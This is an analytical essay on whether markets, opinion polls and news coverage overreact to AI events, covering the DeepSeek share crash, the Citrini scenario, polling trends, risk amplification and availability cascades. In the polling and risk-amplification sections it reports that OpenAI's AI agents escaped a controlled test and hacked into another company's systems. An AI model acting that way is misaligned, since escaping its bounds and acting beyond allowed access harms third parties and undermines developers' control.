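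A fall of 17% was not necessarily too large. In a simple formula for the value of a company, profits grow at a constant rate g forever and investors require a yearly return of r:

value = next year's profit / (r − g)

If r is 10% and g is 7%, the company is worth about 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower g to 6.4%, it is worth about 28 times, or 17% less. So a modest change in beliefs about distant demand for chips could have produced the whole fall. By the end of that week, Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025) similarly described the episode as a measured change in where investors expected AI profits to go.

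Others thought traders had panicked. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that the firm kept its fair value estimate for Nvidia at $130 a share because it expected technology companies to keep buying all the chips they could. Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the next day. A year later, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 58% since the crash, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had called the reaction a "massive overreaction". Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

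Nvidia's shares needed to rise about 20% to undo their 17% fall, but they rose 58%, to about 31% above their price before the crash. Much of that rise must therefore reflect something other than the correction of an overreaction, such as later news about demand for AI. The next-day rebound is better evidence of overreaction because less had happened in between, but it reversed only part of the fall.

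### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, shares fell after an investment research firm published a fictional story rather than a new model, as DeepSeek had. On Sunday, February 22, Citrini Research posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", written with Alap Shah as if looking back from June 2028. In the story, the gains from AI go to the owners of computing power, office workers lose their jobs and stop spending, and the economy collapses. The S&P 500 falls to 3,500, according to *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026). ForkLog counted 24.4 million views on X.

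On Monday, the Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies lost more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the main reason, although its authors had clearly stated that it was not a prediction. Another column, on TheStreet Pro, noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming President Trump's attempts to preserve his tariffs. Its writer accepted that the tariff news had hurt shares but thought that fear of AI had done more damage. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that fiction had "partly caused" the fall, perhaps for the first time.

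Investors were also already nervous about AI. Earlier that month, the AI executive Matt Shumer had written an essay comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached most Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had 85 million views. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) reports an event study of separate news about AI agents, which it dates to February 24. The largest losses were among the companies whose revenue that news most directly threatened. The study's main window ran from the day before to the day after, so it included the Monday when shares fell after the Citrini essay. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole price movement to either event.

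If the essay did cause a large part of the fall, the fall is the closest thing in the market record to an effect of vividness alone, because the essay presented a scenario and no new observation of what AI could do. The columnist at TheStreet Pro had already been discussing the same fears for some time, and thought the essay mainly gave them a specific timeline. A firm could have written such a story whether or not the danger was real, so its publication was hardly evidence of the danger.

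Investors can still react reasonably to fiction. The story might have shown some of them a connection they had missed, such as the effect of office workers' lost income on mortgages. A trader could also have thought the story was nonsense and sold anyway, expecting other people to panic. The price would then have moved even though that trader's beliefs about AI stayed the same.

By Thursday, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. If a persuasive argument caused the fall and Citadel had a better one, prices should have recovered when the rebuttal appeared, and a researcher could check whether they did. A stronger test would compare the companies the essay portrayed as victims with similar companies it left out, because tariff news should have affected both groups alike.

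### Why one recovery rarely proves overreaction

If traders overreact to news, the price should later move back, but a price can also recover after falling by the right amount. Suppose DeepSeek's release had created a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would lose half its value. Its shares should then have fallen by about 17% at once (a third of 50%). Two times out of three, the danger would have passed and the shares would have recovered, even though nobody had made a mistake.

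Prices would almost certainly have recovered if the danger had been imaginary from the start. But a recovery is only about 1.5 times as likely in that case as if the danger had been real, so it is weak evidence that the market overreacted.

Ordinary price movements make a single case even weaker evidence. Suppose traders push a share down 5 percentage points too far and correct the mistake over the following month, while the share typically moves 12 points in a month for other reasons. Those other movements would hide the correction in most individual cases. A researcher would need about 23 independent episodes for the average reversal to be twice its standard error, since (2 × 12 / 5)² is about 23.

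Researchers would also have to choose the episodes before seeing what happened next. People remember the DeepSeek crash partly because Nvidia's shares recovered so strongly, and a sample of famous panics will include too many false alarms.

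## Opinion polls before and after AI events

Share prices mostly reflect what investors believe, but opinion polls can survey the wider public. Polls can show that an event was followed by a change in opinion only if pollsters asked the same question before and after it. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare because most surveys cover a single moment.

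Comparing answers to different poll questions can be very misleading. In June 2025, YouGov found 43% of Americans concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to Guskin's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The different wording probably explains most of the apparent 30-point rise in fear and the 40-point fall within weeks.

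Even with identical wording, two polls will differ somewhat by chance. The margin of error that pollsters publish applies to a single reading. For a change between two readings it is larger:

margin for a change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If both polls have a margin of 3 points, a change has to exceed about 4.2 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

### Concern since ChatGPT

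The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 38% were more concerned than excited in 2022 and 52% in 2023. The figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey, conducted June 22–28, 2026, covered 3,488 people, which implies a margin of error of about 2 points. The 14-point rise in 2023 is therefore far too large to be chance, but the small changes since then could be.

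ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the 14-point rise in concern, but its effect can't be separated from that of later events using Pew's figures. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Pew took its 2022 reading in mid-December, when the chatbot was already famous, and concern was within a point of the 37% recorded in 2021. That comparison is imperfect because, as Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the 2021 question included a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew didn't ask again until the summer of 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause, and prominent researchers had warned of extinction.

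The plateau after 2023 conceals large changes within age groups:

| Age | More concerned, 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

Concern rose by 13 points among the youngest adults after 2023 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. If an event raises concern in one group while concern falls in another, the overall figure could stay the same.

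Gallup's results on whether AI does more harm than good differ from Pew's. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% chose more harm in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 survey covered 3,270 people on May 4–11. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a smaller dip in the share of employed people who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, from 24% in May 2023 to 21% in April 2025, followed by a rise to 30% in March 2026. Gallup's results could be cited as evidence that public fear had faded by 2025, and Pew's as evidence that it had not. They can both be right, because people can remain worried about AI while thinking that it has done about as much good as harm so far.

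YouGov has asked about catastrophe most directly, by asking how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This table combines those who were very or somewhat concerned. The first two figures come from YouGov (2023) and a second YouGov poll (2023), and MarketingProfs reported the third.

| Date | People surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
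| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern rose 6 points in spring 2025, which only brought it back to its November 2023 level. The rise was also barely larger than chance could explain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March poll's was similar, the margin for the change was about 5.7 points.

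The earlier fall is more surprising, because concern about extinction dropped by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024 while AI became much more capable. People may have forgotten the warnings of early 2023. Or they may have felt reassured after using chatbots for a year or two without coming to harm, although that experience is almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

YouGov found that the share of respondents expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Yet the share of workers expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had fallen from 48% in August 2024 to 31%. If a few frightening events had simply made people more pessimistic about AI, both figures should have risen.

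YouGov surveys people who have signed up to its panel. Roser excludes such opt-in polls and cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. A constant bias would cancel out in a comparison of two polls from the same panel, but the bias can change if different people join.

Public warnings about AI don't always change poll results. When Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, human extinction was again widely discussed in the news. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, about the same share as in an earlier poll. Half thought first of effects on everyday life, such as jobs.

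### September 2026

By mid-September 2026, Americans had heard several frightening news stories about AI. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first. A researcher had left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and major AI companies were calling for slower development.

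Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20 said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the change could easily be due to chance. Even if opinion hadn't moved at all, two such polls would differ by at least 3 points about one time in six.

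The "new high" is also only the highest reading since March, when Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question. If opinion hadn't changed, the latest of seven monthly readings would still be the highest one time in seven. Lack of attention doesn't seem to explain the small shift, since 69% of respondents had followed the news about companies calling for slower development.

In the Quinnipiac poll released on September 30, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about human survival. These figures seem to show much greater alarm, but Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for that question. When asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, 53% expected more harm in September, compared with 55% in the March poll of 1,397 people.

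The question that pollsters had also asked before the news was about AI's effect on daily life, which had little to do with the news. People who learned that AI agents had escaped a test could reasonably become more worried about humanity's survival without expecting AI to do them more harm at work or at home. The news may therefore have affected beliefs about catastrophe even though answers about daily life stayed the same.

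Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI, and 33% chose AI agents. If the latest news had dominated people's judgments, more people should have chosen agents, though 33% may be more than would have chosen them in August.

YouGov's longer trend suggests that politics shaped how people interpreted events. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could follow the same news, so a frightening, memorable event should have raised concern in both. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have led some conservatives to discount them. But the trend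 spans three years, and most of the rise among liberals may have come well before September.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide. In its September 18–21 poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Polls in October found plenty of concern about AI, but they can't show whether it had grown or faded since September. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which 27% thought the speed about right and 8% too slow. The ABC News poll, of 2,545 people on October 9–13, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it good. The 57% can't be compared directly with the 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, because the ABC question left almost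 no room for a neutral answer. In the ABC poll, Guskin reports, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The escaped agents may have brought that danger to mind, but there is no earlier figure for comparison. Only repeating one of the September questions could show whether any rise lasted.

A film can stay in someone's memory without determining their main worry. In the Associated Press story, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. But his greatest concern was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

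### Before and after Mythos

The two 2026 surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center offer a better comparison, because mostly the same people answered the same questions in both. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The second survey had a margin of error of 3.48 percentage points. Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April, between the two surveys.

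The share of people expecting AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%. Among the 1,241 people who answered both times, it fell by 1.4 points, with a margin of error from a 5.1-point fall to a 2.3-point rise. Polling the same people twice narrows this range because differences in general outlook between people no longer add noise. The share may have fallen slightly or stayed the same, but it probably didn't rise by more than about 2 points.

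The surveys were sensitive enough to detect a change in opinion. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, and by 12.5 points among those interviewed twice. Many of these people evidently changed their minds about having data centers nearby, while their expectations for the country stayed nearly the same.

Gallup recorded an 8-point rise in "more harm than good" responses between its 2025 survey and May 2026, a few weeks after Mythos was unveiled. Annenberg, which ran its first survey only weeks before the unveiling, found no sign of such a jump afterward. The two pollsters asked different questions, but it seems more likely that most of Gallup's rise came before the unveiling or had causes other than Mythos.

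Mythos may still have had an effect. It might have raised concern while other news lowered it, or the effect might have faded by June. Many people may never have noticed the model. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% before the unveiling and 76% after, so there was no lasting surge in attention. Answering questions about AI in February could also have made participants follow the subject more closely than other people did.

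### Reactions that fade between polls

Suppose an AI accident raises concern by 8 points overnight, and the increase then halves every two weeks. It would be down to 2 points after four weeks and half a point after eight. A yearly survey like Pew's would almost certainly miss it. The plateau since 2023 could therefore include several sharp reactions that had faded by the time Pew asked again.

The sociologist Jason Jones expected events to change public opinion of AI at unpredictable times, so he set up a survey to collect comparable answers before, during and after each event (Jones 2024, *Support for AI Development*). Since April 18, 2024, his automated system has asked 11 Americans a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered.

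On a scale from −3 to +3, average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 daily results to 0.46 in the last 30. Jones concludes that the evidence contradicts stories of extreme change. Support seems to have risen slowly until about April 2025, then declined by roughly one point a year. This shift is consistent with the rise in negative expectations that YouGov found that spring.

The turn is hard to attribute to any one event. Its estimated date has a standard error of 19 days, so it could have come at any time from mid-March to late May. There was a great deal of AI news in those ten weeks, including the publication of *AI 2027* in April. A gradual decline lasting more than a year also doesn't look much like a reaction to one event.

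Eleven people a day are too few to rule out brief reactions. If individual answers typically lie about 1.6 points from the average, one day's result has a margin of error of nearly one point. Comparing the 30 days before an event with the 30 days after would reduce the margin to about a quarter of a point. That is still nearly half of the total decline over two years, so the survey could miss a real but modest jump. It also has the weaknesses of other opt-in polls, because it recruits from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research.

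In April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, an older weekly poll by Jones with a similar question put average support at 4.48 on a scale from 1 to 7. That corresponds to 0.48 on the later scale, almost exactly the level in spring 2026. But respondents to the older poll were asked how much they opposed or supported AI development, while respondents to the newer one are asked whether they agree with a supportive statement. The newer wording may draw more favorable answers.

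### Surveys interrupted by an event

Sometimes an unexpected event happens while pollsters are partway through their interviews. Political scientists have used this accident to study terrorist attacks and political scandals. They compare people who answered just before the event with people who answered just after it:

estimated effect = average answer after − average answer before

The groups polled before and after the event answered the same questions only days apart, which left much less time for other news to affect their answers. If the event was a surprise, nobody in the first group could have been reacting to it. A launch that a company announced in advance would work less well, because people may already have read about it.

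The comparison also requires the two groups to be alike, but people who answer promptly may differ from those who need reminders. In Pew's 2026 results, 59% of people aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of those aged 30 to 49. If a sample was split evenly between these age groups before an event and included only 30- to 49-year-olds after it, concern would appear to drop from 55% to 51% even though nobody had changed their mind. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for every difference between prompt and slow respondents.

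*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT from the two months after its launch. The discussion became more critical, mainly because the people who joined later were more skeptical, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds.

A survey interrupted by an event also needs to be large. If the event divides 1,200 interviews in half, the margin of error for the difference is about 5.7 percentage points. Detecting a change of 3 points, like the one Reuters/Ipsos reported, would take about 2,100 interviews before the event and another 2,100 after it.

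Nobody seems to have published a study of this kind on an AI event, though some of the data needed already exist. Jones publishes every answer, so anyone could compare the answers given just before and just after a particular accident or release. Annenberg interviewed 652 people on June 16–28 and another 668 on July 7–19. If it assigned people to these groups at random, comparing them could reveal the effect of a surprising event between the two periods, but only if the effect was larger than about 7 points.

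Even a well-timed survey would show only that an event changed people's answers, not that people overreacted. Most of these questions also measure concern rather than perceived likelihood. Researchers could learn more by asking for a probability and interviewing the same people again two months later, to check whether estimates that rose after an accident had fallen without any reassuring news.

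## News coverage and the spread of alarm

Few people have witnessed an AI accident, so most of what they know about the dangers of AI comes from the news and from each other. Either source can make a danger seem more common than it is, or leave people unaware of it.

### Causes of death in the newspaper

In 1979, the psychologists Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared causes of death in the United States with their coverage in two local newspapers, one on each coast. Disease killed about 100 times as many people as homicide, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicide. Homicide therefore received about 300 times as many articles per death as disease.

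Our World in Data compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News, and found much the same pattern. Homicides and drug overdoses got heavy coverage, while cancer and heart disease got little. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), which summarizes the comparison, points out that news is about the unusual, and death rates barely change from one day to the next.

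Combs and Slovic also found that people tended to overestimate the causes of death that newspapers covered most heavily. The coverage may have misled them, but the same correlation would appear if editors printed stories about murder because readers already cared about it. It would also appear if murder horrified reporters and readers alike, so that both dwelt on it without either influencing the other.

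Lichtenstein and colleagues told some participants about the likely biases in their estimates and asked them to avoid these biases, but the participants couldn't. This suggests that people can't easily discount what they have seen and heard, whatever its source. However, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann found that media coverage made very little difference to students' estimates.

### Social amplification of risk

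In 1988, the geographer Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk, a theory of why some minor accidents cause an uproar while some deadly hazards cause hardly any.

The process starts with an event that produces signals: information about what happened and hints about what it implies. A train crash kills people but reveals little about trains that passengers didn't already know, while a smaller accident with an unfamiliar technology may suggest that nobody fully controls it.

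The signals then pass through what the theory calls amplification stations, such as scientists, reporters, campaigners, government agencies and friends. Each station selects some of the signals and adds an interpretation. If three stations in a row each make a danger sound 1.5 times as serious, it ends up sounding about 3.4 times as serious. If each makes it sound 0.7 times as serious, it ends up sounding about a third as serious. This weakening is called attenuation, and it can leave people unconcerned about a hazard that kills thousands, such as radon gas in homes.

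People respond to alarming news by refusing to buy a product, suing its maker or demanding new laws. These actions affect other companies and even other technologies, which leads to more news coverage. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it imposed large costs on the whole nuclear industry.

A strong reaction to a small accident can be reasonable under this theory. The AI agents that escaped OpenAI's test in 2026 may have done little damage compared with an ordinary cyberattack, but the escape was evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

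The theory is more useful for describing reactions than for judging them. To say that society has amplified a risk, researchers have to know how large the risk really is. They can measure this for homicide, but not for an AI catastrophe.

### Availability cascades

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that alarm spreads through availability cascades. When people repeat a belief, it becomes easier to recall and so seems more plausible, which leads more people to repeat it.

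In the informational loop, people who know little about a danger go by what others seem to believe. Kuran and Sunstein describe a chain of people deciding whether a waste dump is dangerous. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose danger and safety are equally likely at first, and each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. Ames and Barr each have a hint of danger and say the dump is dangerous. Cotton has a hint that it is safe, but two hints outweigh one, so Cotton also says it is dangerous. Everyone after Cotton is in the same position and calls the dump dangerous, whatever their own hint.

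Ten people now agree that the dump is dangerous. If they had all judged independently, the odds of danger would be about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). But only the first two opinions carried any information, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 (1.5²). If the dump is safe, there is a 16% chance that the first two hints will both be wrong and start a false alarm. One good study could overturn this consensus, because it would have to outweigh just two hints.

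In the reputational loop, people say what will protect their standing. An official who privately thinks a chemical spill is harmless may express concern to avoid seeming callous. Listeners don't know the official's private opinion, so they take the stated concern as evidence of danger, which strengthens the informational loop. As doubters hear fewer people share their doubts, they may eventually drop them.

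Kuran and Sunstein call the campaigners who feed these loops "availability entrepreneurs". Some may be selfish, but many believe what they say. In their theory, a shared fear becomes a cascade only when people's fear starts to frighten others. If millions of people see a plane crash on television and each independently becomes afraid of flying, that is not yet a cascade.

The same feedback loops can suppress concern about a real danger. If people who worry about something look like fanatics, others who share the worry will keep quiet.

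### Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953, the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold it to the local school board for $1. The area became a neighborhood with a school, a playground and more than 200 houses. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in basements at low levels that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in 1978 were not threatening.

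That June, a resident named Lois Gibbs read the stories and began going door to door with a petition. The health department gave residents figures from its studies without explaining them, so people relied on each other's fears, which created the informational loop. In August, the state health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families.

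The reputational loop grew stronger in 1979, when new studies reported very high rates of illness and anyone who questioned them risked being accused of joining a cover-up. Gibbs kept the story in the news, once by taking a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol. In 1980, someone leaked a study that reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents, and the New York Times put it on the front page before the EPA's reviewers had checked it. President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families, and Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

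Scientists later discredited both the illness studies and the chromosome study. Kuran and Sunstein add that an EPA analysis of 6,000 samples found no contamination, and that follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents.

Later evidence weakens that last point. Scott (2008) reported that preliminary results from New York's health department showed higher rates of birth defects and of bladder and kidney cancer among former residents. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaigning newsletter, describes another study in which serious birth defects were about twice as common near the canal as in a comparison group (12.1% against 6.2%). That study left out the first 235 families to move, who had lived closest to the waste.

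The cancer evidence is hard to interpret because the numbers are small. *Cancer incidence among former Love Canal residents* identified 304 cancers among 5,052 people, and any one type would make up only a fraction of these. If researchers expected 15 cases of some type, chance alone would produce 20 or more about one time in eight. *The Final White Wash at Love Canal* accuses the state of deliberately failing to assess the harm properly, but it was published by the Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which Gibbs founded.

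The alarm could also have been reasonable even if the site had proved harmless. In 1978, residents knew there was chemical waste under the school and carcinogens in some basements, and the state's health commissioner was calling it a disaster. Kuran and Sunstein accept that it can be rational to follow others when one knows little. They also argue that the money would have saved more lives if the government had spent it on problems like smoking, which killed about 400,000 Americans a year. That is a good argument about national priorities, but it was not a reason for a family living beside the dump to stay.

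Overreaction is easier to measure in their case of Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples. In 1989, an environmental group estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children, and the television program *60 Minutes* publicized the claim. The EPA's later estimate was one in 250,000, about 60 times lower. By then, apple growers in Washington State had lost at least $125 million. Some scientists still defended the original alarm, but anyone who accepts the EPA's figure can say roughly how far the public overreacted.

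### Which AI risks make the news

Researchers have measured news coverage of AI more thoroughly than the effects of that coverage. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to summarize the harms in each article and sort them into categories. They were left with 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described at least one harm.

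| Type of risk | Share of these articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (such as lost jobs and political deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (such as privacy and discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (such as overreliance on AI) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (such as abusive images) | 8.3% |
| Existential (such as extinction or loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

(An article could fall into several categories.)

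About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, under 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers had collected. Someone who remembers 2023's headlines about extinction might guess a much higher figure. But the percentages are rough. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's classification of 1,060 harms, about 15% were in a plainly wrong category. Paywalls and missing pages also blocked nearly three quarters of the articles they tried to download. The count treats front-page stories and passing mentions equally.

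Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. But in YouGov's American polls, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and hardly changed among conservatives. The comparison is loose, because the article sample covers many countries and ends in 2024, but it doesn't suggest that people simply adopt the fears their news sources mention most.

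In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analyzed 12,385 articles from six countries. They used different categories, and GPT-4o agreed with human judgments much more often than in the first study. The two studies have the same authors, news database and period, so the second isn't independent confirmation of the first.

In the United States, 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered deliberate misuse of AI, compared with 36% from left-leaning outlets. Economic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 37% from left-leaning ones. The two groups sometimes differed on the same risk, with right-leaning outlets worrying that the government would use AI to push left-wing ideas and left-leaning outlets worrying that AI would spread far-right content. When covering the safety of AI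 systems themselves, left-leaning outlets wrote about safeguards that users could easily break, and right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction. Only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so the percentages for those outlets are less certain.

Selective coverage can also distort the evidence experts use. Allaham and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database, which records harms from AI, draws many of its cases from newspapers. Suppose AI causes 100 serious errors one year and 200 the next, while the share that reporters cover rises from 5% to 20%. A database built from those reports would record 5 cases the first year and 40 the second, an eightfold increase, although the number of errors only doubled.

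### The Amsterdam panel

To find out whether coverage changes beliefs, researchers need to know what people read before their opinions changed. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) did this in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year by surveying the same people repeatedly and analyzing 2,056 Dutch articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023. The sample fell from 1,212 people early in the year to 750 by the autumn as people dropped out and the researchers removed careless answers.

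They estimated each person's exposure by combining how often the person read each news outlet with what it had published in the four weeks before each survey:

exposure to tone = sum over outlets of (days read per week × number of ChatGPT articles × average tone)

To measure exposure to the subject alone, they left out the tone.

The share of people who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% to 88%. People who hadn't yet heard of it were more likely to hear of it by the next survey if they had more exposure to news coverage. For an otherwise average person, the predicted chance was 54% with fairly high exposure and 45% with fairly low exposure. But exposure to positive or negative articles had no detectable effect on whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), the average was 3.58 in the first survey and 3.59 in the last.

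The effect on awareness shows that the measure picked up real differences in exposure, but it was crude. It assumed that people kept the reading habits they reported at the start and saw every article in the outlets they read. These assumptions could have hidden a modest effect of tone. The study also asked about ChatGPT's effect on society in general, so coverage of catastrophe might have affected people differently.

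Dubèl and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT would set off a moral panic. Sociologists use this term for a short burst of public alarm in which concern and hostility grow, and most people agree on the threat and exaggerate it. The psychologist Amy Orben describes a cycle in which a new technology causes alarm, politicians ask scientists to investigate, and the scientists start from scratch instead of building on research about the previous technology. They are still working when the next technology arrives and the cycle starts again.

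Several writers had expected ChatGPT to set off the next panic over new technology, but the share of negative sentences about it in the Dutch coverage fell during the year. Dubèl and colleagues suggest that journalists may have learned to cover new technology more calmly, or that the panic had not happened yet. Earlier panics were often about children, few of whom may have been using ChatGPT in 2023. Because there was no panic, the study couldn't test whether news coverage drives one.

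### Is fear of an AI catastrophe a cascade?

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that fear of AI was a moral panic like earlier ones over electric lighting, cars and radio. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued that well-funded campaigners spread the fear.

Past false alarms about new technologies are weaker evidence that AI is safe than they seem. If nearly every important technology causes a panic, whether or not it is dangerous, then a panic about AI is little evidence either way.

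The cascade theory makes predictions that researchers can test more directly. It predicts that concern will follow publicity and spread fastest among people with little knowledge of their own, that people will express more fear in public than they feel in private, and that skeptics will gradually fall silent.

Specialists' concern about AI predates the heavy news coverage, so the coverage explains it poorly. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines might eventually take control. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median was still 5% in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in 2023, after the risk of extinction from AI had become front-page news. These researchers knew more about AI than the public, and their answers didn't appear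 under their names, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

However, this reply doesn't rule out a cascade among everyone else. Experts can hold a belief for good reasons, and the public can then adopt it mainly because other people have. At Love Canal, the EPA was already drafting a law on waste sites before the publicity began. The experts' agreement may also rest on a few influential arguments. Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can be local, confined to a group whose members mostly listen to each other. A long list of signatures on a warning about AI is therefore stronger evidence if many of the signers had worked through the question themselves.

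Many prominent people in the country still publicly dismiss the danger, as President Trump did in September 2026. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives fits separate local cascades better than a national one. Liberals may be reinforcing each other's worry, and conservatives each other's doubt, but the two groups may also just trust different experts.

Researchers could measure the reputational loop with a list experiment. They would show half of a sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "AI could wipe out humanity", and ask each person only how many they agreed with. Averages of 1.9 and 2.3 would imply that about 40% of people privately agree with the extra statement. If 55% agreed when asked openly, some were probably exaggerating their fear. If only 25% did, some were hiding their fear, perhaps because they thought the idea sounded like science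 fiction. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on AI catastrophe.

In a separate essay, *Availability Cascades*, Andreessen writes that the size of a cascade is no guide to how important its subject is. By that standard, even if the fear of AI were shown to have spread through a cascade, it could still be correct.

### Is enthusiasm about AI a cascade?

Hope can spread in the same way as fear. Andreessen's essay on cascades doesn't mention AI, but it describes a start-up founder as an availability entrepreneur whose purpose is to set off a cascade around a product. AI companies have far more money for this than most campaigners do. A manager might buy an AI system because competitors have bought one, and praise it in meetings to avoid looking out of date. Colleagues would then take the praise as evidence that the system works.

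Coverage of AI in medicine shows some of what the theory predicts. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,773 items about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024, including news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. The items were positive overall and became more so over time. Most focused on isolated cases, and few explained that the models generate new text instead of looking up answers. When items mentioned risks, they mostly discussed inaccurate information. Content on TikTok and Reddit, most of which ordinary users create, discussed risks the least.

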